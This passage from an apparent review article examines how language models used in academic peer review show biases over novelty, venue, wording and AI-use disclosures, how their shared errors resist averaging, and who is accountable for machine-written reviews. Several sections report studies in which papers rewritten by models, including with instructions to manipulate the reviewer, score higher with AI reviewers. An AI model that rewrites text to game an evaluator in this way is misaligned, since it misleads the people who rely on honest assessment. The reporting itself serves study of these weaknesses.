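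The difference over clarity is less consistent. *Beyond Imitation* found that most models focused less on clarity than people did when listing strengths, but that three OpenAI models, including GPT-5 mini, focused on it about as much. The GPT-5 mini result contradicts the table. A model's instructions, or the way researchers sort its comments, may therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

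Models also differ in how readily they accept claims of novelty. *PRISM* (2026) found that the reviewing system SEA called the contribution novel in 83% of the claims it made about novelty, compared with 62% for human reviewers and 41% for the system DeepReview. Part of the reason is that agreeing is easier, because a reviewer can support "this is new" by finding nothing similar but has to find a specific earlier paper to support "this is not new".

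These studies cover reviews written by a model, but Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, looked for the same pattern in reviews that people submitted. They used word patterns to identify 9,775 ICLR reviews from 2024 and 2025 that probably had LLM help, and software to label the topic of each sentence. These reviews mentioned originality and clarity less than unassisted ones did. NeurIPS reviews showed little difference.

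The comparison has a serious weakness, because the unassisted reviews came from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, before ChatGPT. Anything else that has changed at ICLR since, such as its review form or mix of reviewers, could have produced the same shift. How often a review mentions an aspect is also a poor guide to what decides its score. In the assisted reviews, the strongest correlation between mentions and score was only 0.06.

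A model that emphasises rigour and praises novelty less often would probably disadvantage a paper with a novel idea but thin experiments. A model like SEA might give the paper more credit for its idea, but that praise wouldn't set it apart if the model calls nearly every paper novel.

Whether it is unfair for a model to favor soundness over novelty depends on the venue. At a journal that asks reviewers only whether a study is sound, the model's priorities would be closer to the policy than those of a reviewer who favors new ideas. ICLR asks reviewers to score a paper's contribution as well as its soundness, so the same priorities would push decisions away from the conference's stated criteria.

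### Prestigious venues and house norms

"Venue bias" can mean that a model favours authors who have published in prestigious venues, papers that cite work from such venues, or papers that suit one venue's norms. There is direct evidence only for the first, from the experiment in which Macharla Vasu and colleagues changed an invented author's publication record.

Direct evidence about citations is hard to find. A suitable experiment would change only where a paper's references had appeared, for instance by listing the same work as a preprint in one version and a conference paper in the other. None of the audits of names, universities and labels described so far did this. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) suggests that models may favor papers with broad reference lists and fashionable topics, but only as a possible explanation of other results.

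AAAI instructed its official system to search only published papers from leading venues, which is the closest thing to a real case of venue bias. Excluding preprints helps to protect anonymity, but excluding smaller journals could make the system miss relevant work. AlDahoul and colleagues warn more broadly that if journal rankings are treated as a mark of credibility, scholars whom prestigious venues exclude for reasons other than merit may lose credibility too.

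An article's journal may also affect its score. Thelwall cites an earlier study in which articles from higher-impact journals received higher scores from a model given only their titles and abstracts. The study could not determine whether those journals publish better articles or their abstracts follow a style that models score more highly.

Scoring by one venue's norms is to some extent unavoidable, because someone has to give the model a standard. Howell and colleagues told their model to act as a specialist reviewer for "a top general science journal" and showed it abstracts of recent cutting-edge papers in the field. The scores therefore measure how well a paper fits that kind of journal. A specialist journal that used the same instructions would risk penalising the narrow, careful studies it exists to publish.

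The instructions and examples a model receives can change its scores a great deal. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, GPT-5-mini gave an 8 to 66% of the ICLR papers without example papers showing what each score meant, and to 50% with them. When told to review as the most critical member of a leading committee, it gave 7% an 8 and 73% a 6. The experiment changed how strict the model was, but not which venue's preferences it followed.

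Evidence from finance suggests that models can detect qualities associated with publication in leading journals. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), papers that a model scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in one of the top three finance journals within two years. This is an increase of 2.9 percentage points on a base rate of 6.5%, after controlling for the authors' reputations. The useful information came from the model's judgements of correctness and exposition, and adding a referee guide did not help.

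A study that uses publication in three journals as its measure of quality can't show whether the model recognised good papers or learned those journals' preferences. Testing this would require having a model score the same papers under two venues' guidelines, then comparing its scores with those of each venue's reviewers. The risk paper would be a good candidate, since a conference on fairness and a conference on new algorithms could reasonably disagree about it.

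### What a rewrite does to the score

Sensitivity to wording is easier to test because researchers can reword a paper without changing its findings. Baumann and colleagues had language models rewrite 60 ICLR 2026 papers with no new experiments. They tested 24 combinations of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. On average, the rewritten papers scored 0.45 points higher on a scale of 1 to 10. The increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination and tended to be larger with GPT reviewers than with Claude reviewers.

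Most of the changes in the rewritten papers were stylistic, such as more frequent use of cautious words like "may" and emphatic ones like "robust". But some edits added interpretations that the experiments did not support, and one of the four sets of instructions asked for text that would manipulate the reviewer. The result is therefore strong evidence that a paper's score can rise without better science, but it is less clear how much of the rise came from wording alone.

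The simulation by Li and colleagues included a cleaner test, in which a model polished human-written papers paragraph by paragraph and kept the original results. With 40% of the text polished, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, a smaller gain that could still matter for papers near a threshold of 6.

Papers written entirely by a model did better still. GPT-5.5 gave them an average score of 5.77, compared with 5.44 for the matching human papers, and the other two reviewing models also preferred them, by 0.17 and 0.14 points. A model had invented the LLM-written papers' results, and nobody had run the experiments. Stronger results can't explain the preference, because the researchers capped each claimed improvement at the size reported in the matching human paper.

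People did not share the preference for LLM-written papers. Li and colleagues took the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the LLM-written paper and showed them to 13 people with graduate training in computer science, who chose the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the LLM-written one in 33.3%. The check was small, three of the 13 were co-authors of the study, and the researchers had removed figures and appendices to hide where the papers came from. Real reviewing may also differ from the simulation. Sharma and colleagues found that LLM-assisted reviews at ICLR did not particularly favour LLM-written papers after accounting for quality.

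Baumann and colleagues argue that their AI rewrites, made without human oversight, served the reviewing model's preferences instead of the science. They also found that the rewritten papers resembled each other more than the originals did. They accept that AI can improve readability, and authors could argue that a clearer paper deserves a higher score. Baumann and colleagues' case would be stronger if human readers had judged whether the rewritten papers were easier to understand.

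*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used both human readers and AI reviewers. The study had models revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. When the request mentioned a reviewer's likely concerns, recent GPT models added many qualifications, such as a remark that the results "do not by themselves establish" a conclusion. Two AI reviewers, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored these versions higher than lightly polished ones. For paragraphs revised by GPT-6-astra, the gain was 1.22 points out of 10.

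The polished and the defensive versions differed in several ways, so the researchers then deleted only the qualifications. The overall score fell by 0.82 points. It fell further when more text was deleted, so part of the drop may reflect lost content, but even small cuts lowered the score.

By contrast, four doctoral students in computer science found GPT-6-astra's defensive paragraphs harder to read than the polished ones, rating them 5.05 out of 7 for ease of reading compared with 5.75, and thought the authors sounded much less certain. Two other annotators checked 60 of the added qualifications against the full papers and agreed that 36 added nothing new for a careful reader, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. AI reviewers were therefore rewarding many sentences that made the paragraphs worse for human readers.

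Some of the caution was justified, however. Where GPT-6-astra withdrew a claim, the annotators usually found that the original had overstated its case. The paper tested on two small datasets probably should say that they prove little, and a reviewer is right to reward it for saying so. The bias is in giving extra credit for caveats that repeat what the paper has already said.

### Statements about the use of AI

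Since its 2027 edition, ICLR has required every submission to include a section on how the authors used AI, which a model reviewing the paper will normally read. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) tested whether this section affects the score. They took 150 submissions to ICLR 2027 and replaced only the text of that section, using up to nine versions. One said the authors had used no AI. Others disclosed AI help with writing, code or research, or said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments while the authors reviewed each step. The most extreme said that AI had done everything.

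Six AI reviewers produced 23,652 reviews of these papers. Five of the reviewers were language models from Anthropic and Google, and the sixth, Jev, gives a probability for each possible rating instead of writing text. The table shows how much each statement changed the average rating compared with the statement of no AI use on the same papers. Ratings run from 0 to 10, and the models gave them without writing a review first.

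| AI reviewer | AI helped with writing | AI agent ran the experiments | AI did all the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.01 | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.03 | −0.13 (not significant) | −0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.07 | −0.14 (not significant) | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.03 | −0.09 (not significant) | −0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.06 | −0.48 | −0.52 |

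No reviewer significantly penalised AI assistance with writing, code or research. A small effect is possible, but the confidence intervals exclude a penalty larger than 0.21 points. Jev, Sonnet and Argon gave the paper a lower score because of the agent's role, and every reviewer marked down a paper that AI had produced alone. Asking the models to write a review first usually reduced the penalties.

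Even a small average penalty can cause some papers to be rejected. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer accepts the best-rated 27.4% of papers, then added the agent statement to one accepted paper at a time. With the reviewers that penalised the statement, the rejection rate for these papers was 8 to 18 percentage points higher than when the same reviewer reread the unchanged paper. With a finer score from Jev, calculated as the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probability, the increase was 77 points. With this score, many accepted papers were just above the cutoff, so a slight drop was enough for them to be rejected.

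Leysen and colleagues regard the lower score as a bias because the models gave it without checking any code or data, although the experiments described were identical. They compare it to marking a paper down because a master's student collected the data instead of a professor. In their view, doubt should lead a reviewer to examine the work more closely.

As with a university's reputation, the argument is weaker for what a reviewer has to take on trust. If agents make more undetected errors than people do, a slightly lower score would be a rough but reasonable adjustment. The study did not test whether they do, and the reviewers did not apply a common adjustment, since the same statement lowered scores by 0.48 points with one model and by almost nothing with others. The penalty for a paper that AI did alone is easier to defend, partly because the statement disclosing this was the only one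 on AI use in which the authors did not take responsibility for the content.

People may react the same way. Leysen and colleagues know of no study testing whether a statement about AI help changes a human reviewer's score, but they cite an experiment in which such a note slightly lowered both people's and models' ratings of a news article.

Whether or not the discount is justified, it gives authors a reason to understate what an agent did, which is the information the rule is meant to collect. Leysen and colleagues suggest that venues keep requiring the statement but consider hiding it from the AI reviewer. Venues can do this easily because, unlike a paper's topic or prose, the statement isn't needed to judge the work.

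## How small biases are amplified across many reviews

Most biases measured so far are small. Listing a famous university on a paper or polishing its prose usually raises a model's score by less than half a point, and two human reviewers of the same paper often differ by more than that. Critics worry that these small shifts will add up to large effects because language models take part in so many reviews.

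### Three meanings of amplification

A bias is amplified when it affects decisions more than it did when people reviewed without language models. The claim that language models amplify bias can mean any of three things, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

The audits of names and universities neither support nor refute the claim that the model is more biased than the people it helps or replaces, because none of them tested people alongside the models.

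A model's bias reaches more papers than a human reviewer's. A prejudiced reviewer at ICML writes about five reviews a year, while a popular chatbot may be used for thousands. If a share p of all reviews involves a model, and those reviews are spread at random, a paper with four reviews has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)⁴ of getting at least one such review. Russo Latona and colleagues estimated that p was 15.8% at ICLR 2024, which gives a chance of 50%. They found that 49.4% of submissions had at least one. In Baumann and colleagues' analysis of decisions at ICLR 2026, 8,108 of 14,174 papers (57%) had at least one fully generated review.

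A model used for many reviews can do harm even if it is less biased than a typical human reviewer. Suppose half of all human reviewers add 0.3 points to papers from famous universities and the other half subtract 0.3. These biases cancel out on average, but a model that always adds 0.1 would favour famous universities across the whole conference. If human reviewers are all biased in the same direction, though, their biases don't cancel out either, so the model's wider use adds nothing new. Most experiments on prestige suggest that people are biased in the same direction, at least when they can see authors' names.

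The remaining claim is that several reviews of one paper share errors because they come from the same or similar models. Venues collect several reviews partly so that mistakes cancel out, but shared errors don't cancel out.

### Why averaging does not remove a shared error

The error in a review score is everything in it apart from the paper's merit. The errors of single reviews have variance σ², which measures how widely they scatter, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two reviews of the same paper. The errors are unrelated when ρ = 0 and identical when ρ = 1.

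The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus a term for every pair that moves together. With n reviews there are n variances and n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the sum of the errors has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Adding reviews shrinks the second part of the variance but not the first, ρσ². With four reviews, the variance falls to 0.25σ² if their errors are unrelated, but only to 0.625σ² if ρ = 0.5, the same as with 1.6 independent reviews.

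| Number of reviews | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² |
| 2 | 0.50σ² | 0.60σ² | 0.75σ² |
| 4 | 0.25σ² | 0.40σ² | 0.63σ² |
| 8 | 0.13σ² | 0.30σ² | 0.56σ² |
| Very many | 0 | 0.20σ² | 0.50σ² |

The formula also applies to human reviewers. If reviewers trained in the same tradition all undervalue the same kind of work, their errors are correlated, and adding a tenth reviewer from that tradition will not correct the shared bias. The formula does not account for leniency, which changes no rankings if every paper gets the same lenient reviewer.

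In this formula, ρ is the correlation between reviewers' errors, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between their scores. Two perfect reviewers would make no errors, but their scores would correlate at 1. Two models may agree because both recognise a good paper or because both make the same mistake. Telling these apart requires an independent measure of a paper's merit, which peer review doesn't have. Researchers use human scores or the venue's decisions instead, and both are unreliable.

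### How much human committees disagree

The best measurement of that unreliability comes from an experiment at NeurIPS in 2021. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the organisers copied a random 10% of submissions and sent each copy to a separate committee, with its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair. The committees did not know about the experiment. When the reviews came out, 882 of the copied papers were still under consideration.

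The two committees made different decisions on 203 papers, or 23.0%. They accepted 22.7% of papers on average, so two committees choosing at random at that rate would have disagreed on 35.1% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, so about half the programme would have changed if the conference had repeated its reviewing. A 2014 experiment at NeurIPS gave nearly the same figure, 49.5%, although the conference grew more than fivefold between the two experiments.

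Some of the disagreement was over papers that could fairly have gone either way. Area chairs had marked which of their decisions were close, and if a disagreement is counted as agreement when reversing a close decision would have resolved it, the inconsistency drops to 16.0%. The committees disagreed much more about which papers to choose for special presentation. They chose 29 and 25, with only three in common.

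Averaging still helped. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before any discussion, while the scores of two individual human reviewers at ICLR 2026 correlated at 0.18. The conferences and years differ, but the formula predicts a gap in that direction when reviewers' errors are largely independent.

Inconsistency among human reviewers also gives rejected authors a second chance, since the second committee accepted 14.9% of the papers that the first had rejected. A single model used at every conference would probably raise the same objection each time.

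### How alike AI reviews are

Baumann and colleagues tested whether AI reviews are less varied than human ones. They used software to turn each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, then compared the lists. A similarity near 1 means two reviews cover nearly the same things in nearly the same way.

Researchers had agents built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 papers from ICLR 2026. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews. When the researchers compared only the weaknesses and questions, the human average fell to 0.658 and the AI average only to 0.835, so similar summaries don't fully explain the likeness. The agents also reused phrases across papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no phrase reached 1% in samples of the conference's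 own reviews.

Both agents worked from the same long prompt with the same required headings, which must account for some of the similarity between their reviews. Real reviewers use different prompts and models, and the difference was much smaller among the 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews. Fully generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, against 0.467 for all other reviews. The difference appeared in all 21 subject areas, so it is probably real, but comparing reviews of different papers reveals little about whether two reviewers of the same paper make the same mistake.

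Gusev used a language model to extract the individual criticisms from ICLR reviews and match those that made the same point. Reviews of the same paper have come to overlap more in what they criticise, not only in how they word it. But the overlap also rose between reviews that the detector did not flag. Either reviewers use models in ways that leave no trace in the text, or something else is making reviews more alike. Gusev also notes that the model may make errors in matching.

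#### Scores that agree with each other

Baumann and colleagues also compared scores. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and spacing and 0 is none.

| Scores compared | Correlation | Pairs of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers, all of ICLR 2026 | 0.18 | 112,180 |
| Two human reviewers, the 60 papers | 0.14 | 359 |
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 | 60 |
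| GPT-5.1 and a human reviewer | 0.26 | 238 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a human reviewer | 0.12 | 238 |
| Either model and a human reviewer | 0.15 | 476 |

The models agreed with a human reviewer about as well as another human did, so their low correlation with one human score mostly reflects how noisy that score is. This makes the contrast between 0.49 and 0.15, which Baumann and colleagues present as a failure of AI reviewers, look less damning.

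If model and human scores both reflected a paper's merit plus unrelated errors, the correlation between a model and a person should be roughly 0.26. That is √(0.49 × 0.14), the square root of the correlation between the two models multiplied by the correlation between two people. GPT-5.1's correlation with people was exactly 0.26, while Claude's was less than half that. So at least part of what the two models agreed on was probably not the merit that human reviewers recognise. It could be a shared mistake, or a real quality that people overlook. With only 60 papers, the correlation between the models could easily be anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.66.

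*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports nearly the same agreement among a different set of models, which reviewed papers for a 2025 event that invited work written by AI. The scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had an average correlation of 0.48. All three had the same instructions, which the organisers had tuned to match human scores on past ICLR papers, so some of the agreement may come from the tuning.

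#### Predicting the conference's decision

Baumann and colleagues then asked which scores better predicted whether ICLR accepted a paper. They measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the scores separate accepted from rejected papers perfectly.

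Among the 8,015 papers with at least one human-labelled and one AI-labelled review, the average human score ranked the accepted paper above the rejected one in 82.2% of accepted-rejected pairs, compared with 71.0% for the average AI score.

There are two reasons to discount this gap. First, most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of three scores is less noisy than a single score. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two of each, the gap shrank from 0.112 to 0.047. Second, the chairs saw the reviews when they made their decisions, and may have paid less attention to those that read like a chatbot's. Both human and AI scores therefore influenced the decisions they were used to predict, but the AI scores perhaps had less influence.

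All the reviews together did better than the human reviews alone, with an AUC of 0.884. The same objection applies, since the chairs read all of them, but the result means the chairs did not ignore the AI-labelled reviews.

#### Panels of different models

A venue could try to reduce shared errors by using models from several companies. Yuxiang Wei and colleagues tested this with eight models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences, as described in Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026). The panel of eight agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. Together, the eight reviews still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had noted, though that measure doesn't count problems that only the models raised.

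Letting the models read each other's reviews brought their ratings closer together, but no closer to the human ratings. This is worrying for any system in which AI reviewers discuss a paper, because a chair might mistake their growing agreement for growing accuracy.

The researchers also had nine models act as chairs. All nine contradicted the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. The lower figure was expected because the conferences had based their decisions on the human reviews. More importantly, the models could all agree with one another and still differ from the conference. Unanimous human committees can also disagree with each other. At NeurIPS in 2021, two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers, even though each committee was unanimous.

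### Asking the same model again

If different models share some of their errors, repeated runs of one model should share nearly all of them. Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports that the most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna did so for a little over 30%. But all ten scores stayed within one point for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model.

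Voss considers it a basic failure for a reviewer to give a paper a 6 one week and a 7 the next. One point can decide whether a borderline paper is accepted. But human reviewing does far worse by this standard, since a second NeurIPS committee rejected half of the papers the first had accepted.

Other tests also found that the noise is modest but depends on the model. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had models review ten papers ten times each. Scores for the same paper typically varied by about 0.5 points with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but by 1.24 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash. When Leysen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for a rating without a review, it changed its rating on a second reading for only 6% of papers.

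*APRES* (2026) treats such consistency as an argument for AI reviewers, because their decisions change less on a rerun than those of human committees. Authors would prefer a process that didn't depend on luck, but consistent reviews can still be wrong. A reviewer who gives every paper a 6 is perfectly consistent but useless, and a model that undervalues a topic every time is consistent too. Repeating the review removes random error but not the error that every run shares.

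*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) shows that the benefit of averaging a model's repeated ratings shrinks quickly. A model rated about 230 papers five times from their abstracts. The rank correlation with the reference ranking was 0.396 for one run, 0.460 for the average of two runs, and 0.482 for the average of all five.

### Leniency and compression in submitted reviews

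Most of the evidence so far comes from reviews that researchers generated themselves. Sharma and colleagues applied their 15% threshold for LLM assistance to more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML to test whether reviews written with an LLM favour papers written with one.

An initial comparison of ICLR reviews from 2024 and 2025 seemed to show that LLM-assisted reviews clearly favoured LLM-assisted papers. After adjusting for subject area, LLM-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.253 points higher than unassisted reviews did, and LLM-assisted papers 0.629 points higher, an apparent extra gain of 0.376 points for the LLM-assisted papers.

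But that regression compares different papers, and LLM-assisted papers differ from others in more than their wording. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared the two scores within each of the 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review. Scores from LLM-assisted reviews were still higher, by 0.244 points for human-written papers and 0.340 for LLM-assisted ones. The difference between those two gaps, 0.096 points, was smaller than in the regression and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058).

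To find out why LLM-assisted papers gained more than other papers from LLM-assisted reviews, researchers set aside one human review of each paper as a rough measure of its quality. The weakest papers scored 0.4 to 0.5 points higher in LLM-assisted reviews than in human reviews, but the gap disappeared for good papers. LLM-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest. They gained more mainly because a larger share of them were weak.

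This explanation convincingly accounts for most of the effect, but it doesn't rule out a little favouritism. One human review is a poor measure of quality, as the NeurIPS experiment showed. In a separate regression for papers of middling quality, the extra favour was about 0.5 points and statistically significant. The comparison within papers found nothing significant there, but it included only 66 LLM-assisted papers with a rating of 5 and 65 with a rating of 6.

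#### What a model does without a person

The scores above come from people who used a model in some way. To see what a model does alone, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers from the 2025 conferences. They avoided GPT-5 because its training data might have included the real reviews.

GPT-4o gave almost every ICLR paper a 6 or a 7, regardless of quality. On average, its scores were higher than the human reviewers' scores by 1.62 points for human-written papers and 2.25 points for LLM-assisted papers. Among accepted papers, the difference was about 0.7 points for both kinds.

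The pattern combines leniency with compression, in which weak and strong papers receive nearly the same score. A venue can correct leniency by subtracting a constant from every score, but compression is harder to correct because the scores lack most of the information needed to tell the papers apart.

Compression also means that the same review can raise a weak paper's average and lower a strong paper's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three human reviewers give a weak paper an average of 4 and a strong paper an average of 8, and that a fourth review gives both 6.5. The weak paper's average rises to 4.63 and the strong paper's falls to 7.63. If every paper had one such review, the ranking would stay the same. When only some papers have one, a weak paper can overtake a slightly better paper that four people reviewed. Uneven leniency therefore creates a bias in favour of papers that happen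 to get the lenient reviewer.

Scores in the reviews that people submitted with LLM help were much less compressed than GPT-4o's own. They leaned towards the middle of the scale but still separated good papers from bad ones. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewers had lowered the model's score, asked it to be critical, or used it only to write up opinions they already held.

GPT-4o is also an old model. Leysen and colleagues had six newer reviewers rate the same 150 papers, and the average ratings ranged from 3.95 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 8.43 for Jev. Jev and two Gemini models rated at least 96% of the papers a weak accept or better, while Haiku rated only 7% that high. Some models are therefore still lenient, but it is no longer safe to assume that all of them are.

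### From scores to decisions

Higher review scores amplify a bias only if they change the chair's decisions. Russo Latona and colleagues looked for such an effect at ICLR 2024, starting with papers that had one review flagged as AI-generated by the detector GPTZero and at least two human reviews. On average, the flagged review scored 0.14 points higher than a human review of the same paper.

The researchers then paired papers that had exactly one flagged review with papers that had none. Both papers in a pair had the same number of reviews, and all their scores but one were identical. If a paper had human scores of 5 and 6 and a flagged review with an 8, its partner would also have a 5 and a 6, plus a third human score that could be anything. Among the candidates, the researchers chose the partner whose abstract and reviews were closest in content to the first paper's. This gave them 2,580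 pairs.

Papers with a flagged review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. The effect was largest where one score could change the decision. When the shared scores averaged between 5 and 6, human-reviewed papers had a 73.6% chance of acceptance, and a flagged review added 4.9 percentage points.

If the flagged reviews caused the difference, the total effect was moderate. About 2,600 papers had exactly one flagged review, and 3.1% of them is roughly 80 extra acceptances at a conference that accepted 2,260 papers. Random disagreement between reviewers changes far more decisions, but it helps and harms authors equally often. The 80 extra acceptances would all have gone to papers with a flagged review and, because the conference had limited room, taken places from papers reviewed only by people.

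It is uncertain whether the reviews caused the higher acceptance rate. The study matched similar papers but did not match reviewers. Reviewers who used a chatbot in late 2023 may have been busier, less experienced or more generous, and might have given the same high scores without it. The detector also can't distinguish reviewers who asked for better grammar from those who asked for a verdict. And because the study measured acceptance rather than quality, it can't show that the extra papers accepted deserved rejection.

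ICML's randomised trial avoids selection bias from who chooses to use a model. Kim and colleagues found effects close to zero in the trial, but neither of its rules allowed reviewers to ask a model for a judgement.

Chairs also seem to discount some of the leniency of LLM-assisted reviews. Sharma and colleagues found that the score fell on the same side of the acceptance line as the final decision in 77.7% of human reviews and 73.8% of LLM-assisted reviews. Among papers that another reviewer had scored 5, just below the line, 91.6% of the LLM-assisted reviews that disagreed with the decision had favoured a paper the conference rejected.

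#### The chair's own use of a model

A chair who also uses a model can bring the leniency back in the meta-review, where there is only one opinion. By the same 15% criterion, about 49% of ICLR meta-reviews in 2025 were LLM-assisted, a much higher share than among reviews. Sharma and colleagues found that, among papers with the same average score, spread of scores and subject area, those with an LLM-assisted meta-review had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. For a paper that would otherwise have a 50% chance, this corresponds to about 55%.

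The next experiment suggests that the leniency of LLM-assisted meta-reviews did not come from chairs going along with a lenient model. GPT-4o wrote a meta-review and made a decision for each of 230 ICLR 2025 papers, based on their reviews. It accepted 19.1% of them, whereas the real chairs had accepted 46.5%. The chairs had also accepted every paper it accepted, so it picked out the obvious successes and rejected the rest. If chairs had been copying such decisions, LLM-assisted meta-reviews would have been harsher than the others.

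Sharma and colleagues suggest that chairs may use a model more often when they accept a paper, because an acceptance mostly needs a summary, while a rejection needs a careful argument. Lenient chairs may also like using models more. In either case, the chair would have made the same decision without the model. The 24% is therefore weak evidence that models influence chairs' decisions, although chairs might well use newer models differently.

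### Whether a shared bias is easier to correct

Some people see a shared bias as an advantage because it is easier to find and correct. Among the faults of human reviewing, King and Worthington list low agreement between reviewers, bias over authors, topics and methods, missed errors and resistance to unorthodox findings. These faults are spread over thousands of people who each write a handful of reviews, so a conference has no practical way to find out that one reviewer undervalues theory papers. But it can have a model review the same paper a thousand times with different names on it. If the model adds 0.3 points for a famous university, the conference can hide the university, change the instructions or subtract the 0.3, and the fix works for every paper.

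Baumann and colleagues reply that human errors differ between reviewers and partly cancel when a chair combines several reviews, while the errors of models trained on similar data do not. They add that learning to game one human reviewer doesn't help an author with the next, whereas a single rewriting strategy raised scores with every model they tested. They also doubt that anyone can show AI is less biased than human reviewers, because there is no ground truth for a paper's quality.

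The distinction between human and model biases holds for individual quirks, but it understates the effect of prejudices that human reviewers share. One reviewer's dislike of long appendices will cancel against a colleague's fondness for them, but a preference for famous authors that nearly all reviewers share will not cancel, for the same mathematical reason that a model's biases don't. Bias towards particular universities can be detected without knowing how good a paper is, by changing only the university and checking whether the score changes. The lack of ground truth is a serious obstacle to measuring biases of topic and taste, because changing those details changes the paper itself.

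Correcting scores also requires the venue to know which model produced them, because subtracting three points would correct Jev's scores but badly distort Haiku's. The venue knows the model for an official AI review, but not for the much larger number of reviews that people write with a chatbot of their own choice, often without saying so.

Even when the model is known, a correction to its scores may not last or may not suit every paper. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) traced how verdicts shift between versions of a model and concluded that venues should control the version they use and validate their thresholds. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) found that showing a model past scores and telling it to score lower brought its average score closer to the human average but made its ranking of papers agree less with the human ranking. Differences between fields remained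 after the same correction was applied to all papers, so a venue that adjusts a model's scores against human ones would have to do so separately for each field.

Correction therefore works well against a stable, measured bias in a model that the venue runs itself, and leniency is the easiest example. It works poorly against compression, errors that nobody has thought to test for, and undisclosed use. For these problems, a venue still depends on reviewers whose mistakes differ from the model's, and it loses that protection if those reviewers take their opinions from the model.

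## Who is accountable for a review written with a language model

A venue that relies on its reviewers to catch a model's mistakes has to be able to ask them to explain their opinions. The chair usually knows who submitted a review and can ask them. But a reviewer who pasted in a chatbot's answer may have no reasons of their own to give, even if the answer was right.

### What accountability involves

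An accountable reviewer can explain a judgement, corrects it if it turns out to be wrong, and faces some consequence if it was careless. Suppose a reviewer writes that a paper never compares its method with the obvious alternative, and the authors reply that the comparison is in an appendix. An accountable reviewer can say which comparison they meant, withdraws the criticism if the appendix answers it, and loses some standing with the chair if they never opened the appendix.

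A reviewer can be accountable in some ways but not others. A reviewer who copied a criticism from a chatbot can withdraw it without knowing what it was based on. A conference can punish that reviewer, but this won't give the authors an explanation of the criticism.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) draws on earlier philosophers for a similar account. A responsible person is someone who should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or someone whom others can rightly praise, thank, blame or resent. Either way, the person needs control over what they did, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. A reviewer who never read the paper lacks the relevant facts, but this is a poor excuse because they could have read it.

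In *Fighting reviewer fatigue or amplifying bias?*, Hosseini and Horbach (2023) ask reviewers to disclose any use of a language model, including the prompts, the date and the parts of the manuscript they entered. They also ask reviewers to accept full responsibility for the accuracy, tone, reasoning and originality of their reports. They ask for both because disclosure tells the chair how a review was written but doesn't make anyone accountable for its content, and a reviewer could disclose everything and still be unable to defend the criticisms.

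Bozkurt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Scholarly Peer Review*, reports that the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics do not let authors list AI tools as co-authors, because a tool cannot take responsibility for the work. On their view, then, an author must be accountable. But a person can be accountable without being an author, as when a chair answers for a decision that depends largely on other people's reviews.

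The more accurate reviewer can be the one that cannot be held accountable. In King and Worthington's comparison, Claude's claims contradicted the manuscript about a third as often as the paid experts' claims did, but only the experts could have answered for theirs.

### The argument that language models weaken accountability

The worry about signed but machine-written reviews has four steps:

1. A review is a judgement that someone must be able to defend.
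2. Nobody can defend a judgement without having formed it or checked it.
3. Language models let people sign a review without doing either.
4. Anonymity and imperfect detection hide this from authors and chairs.

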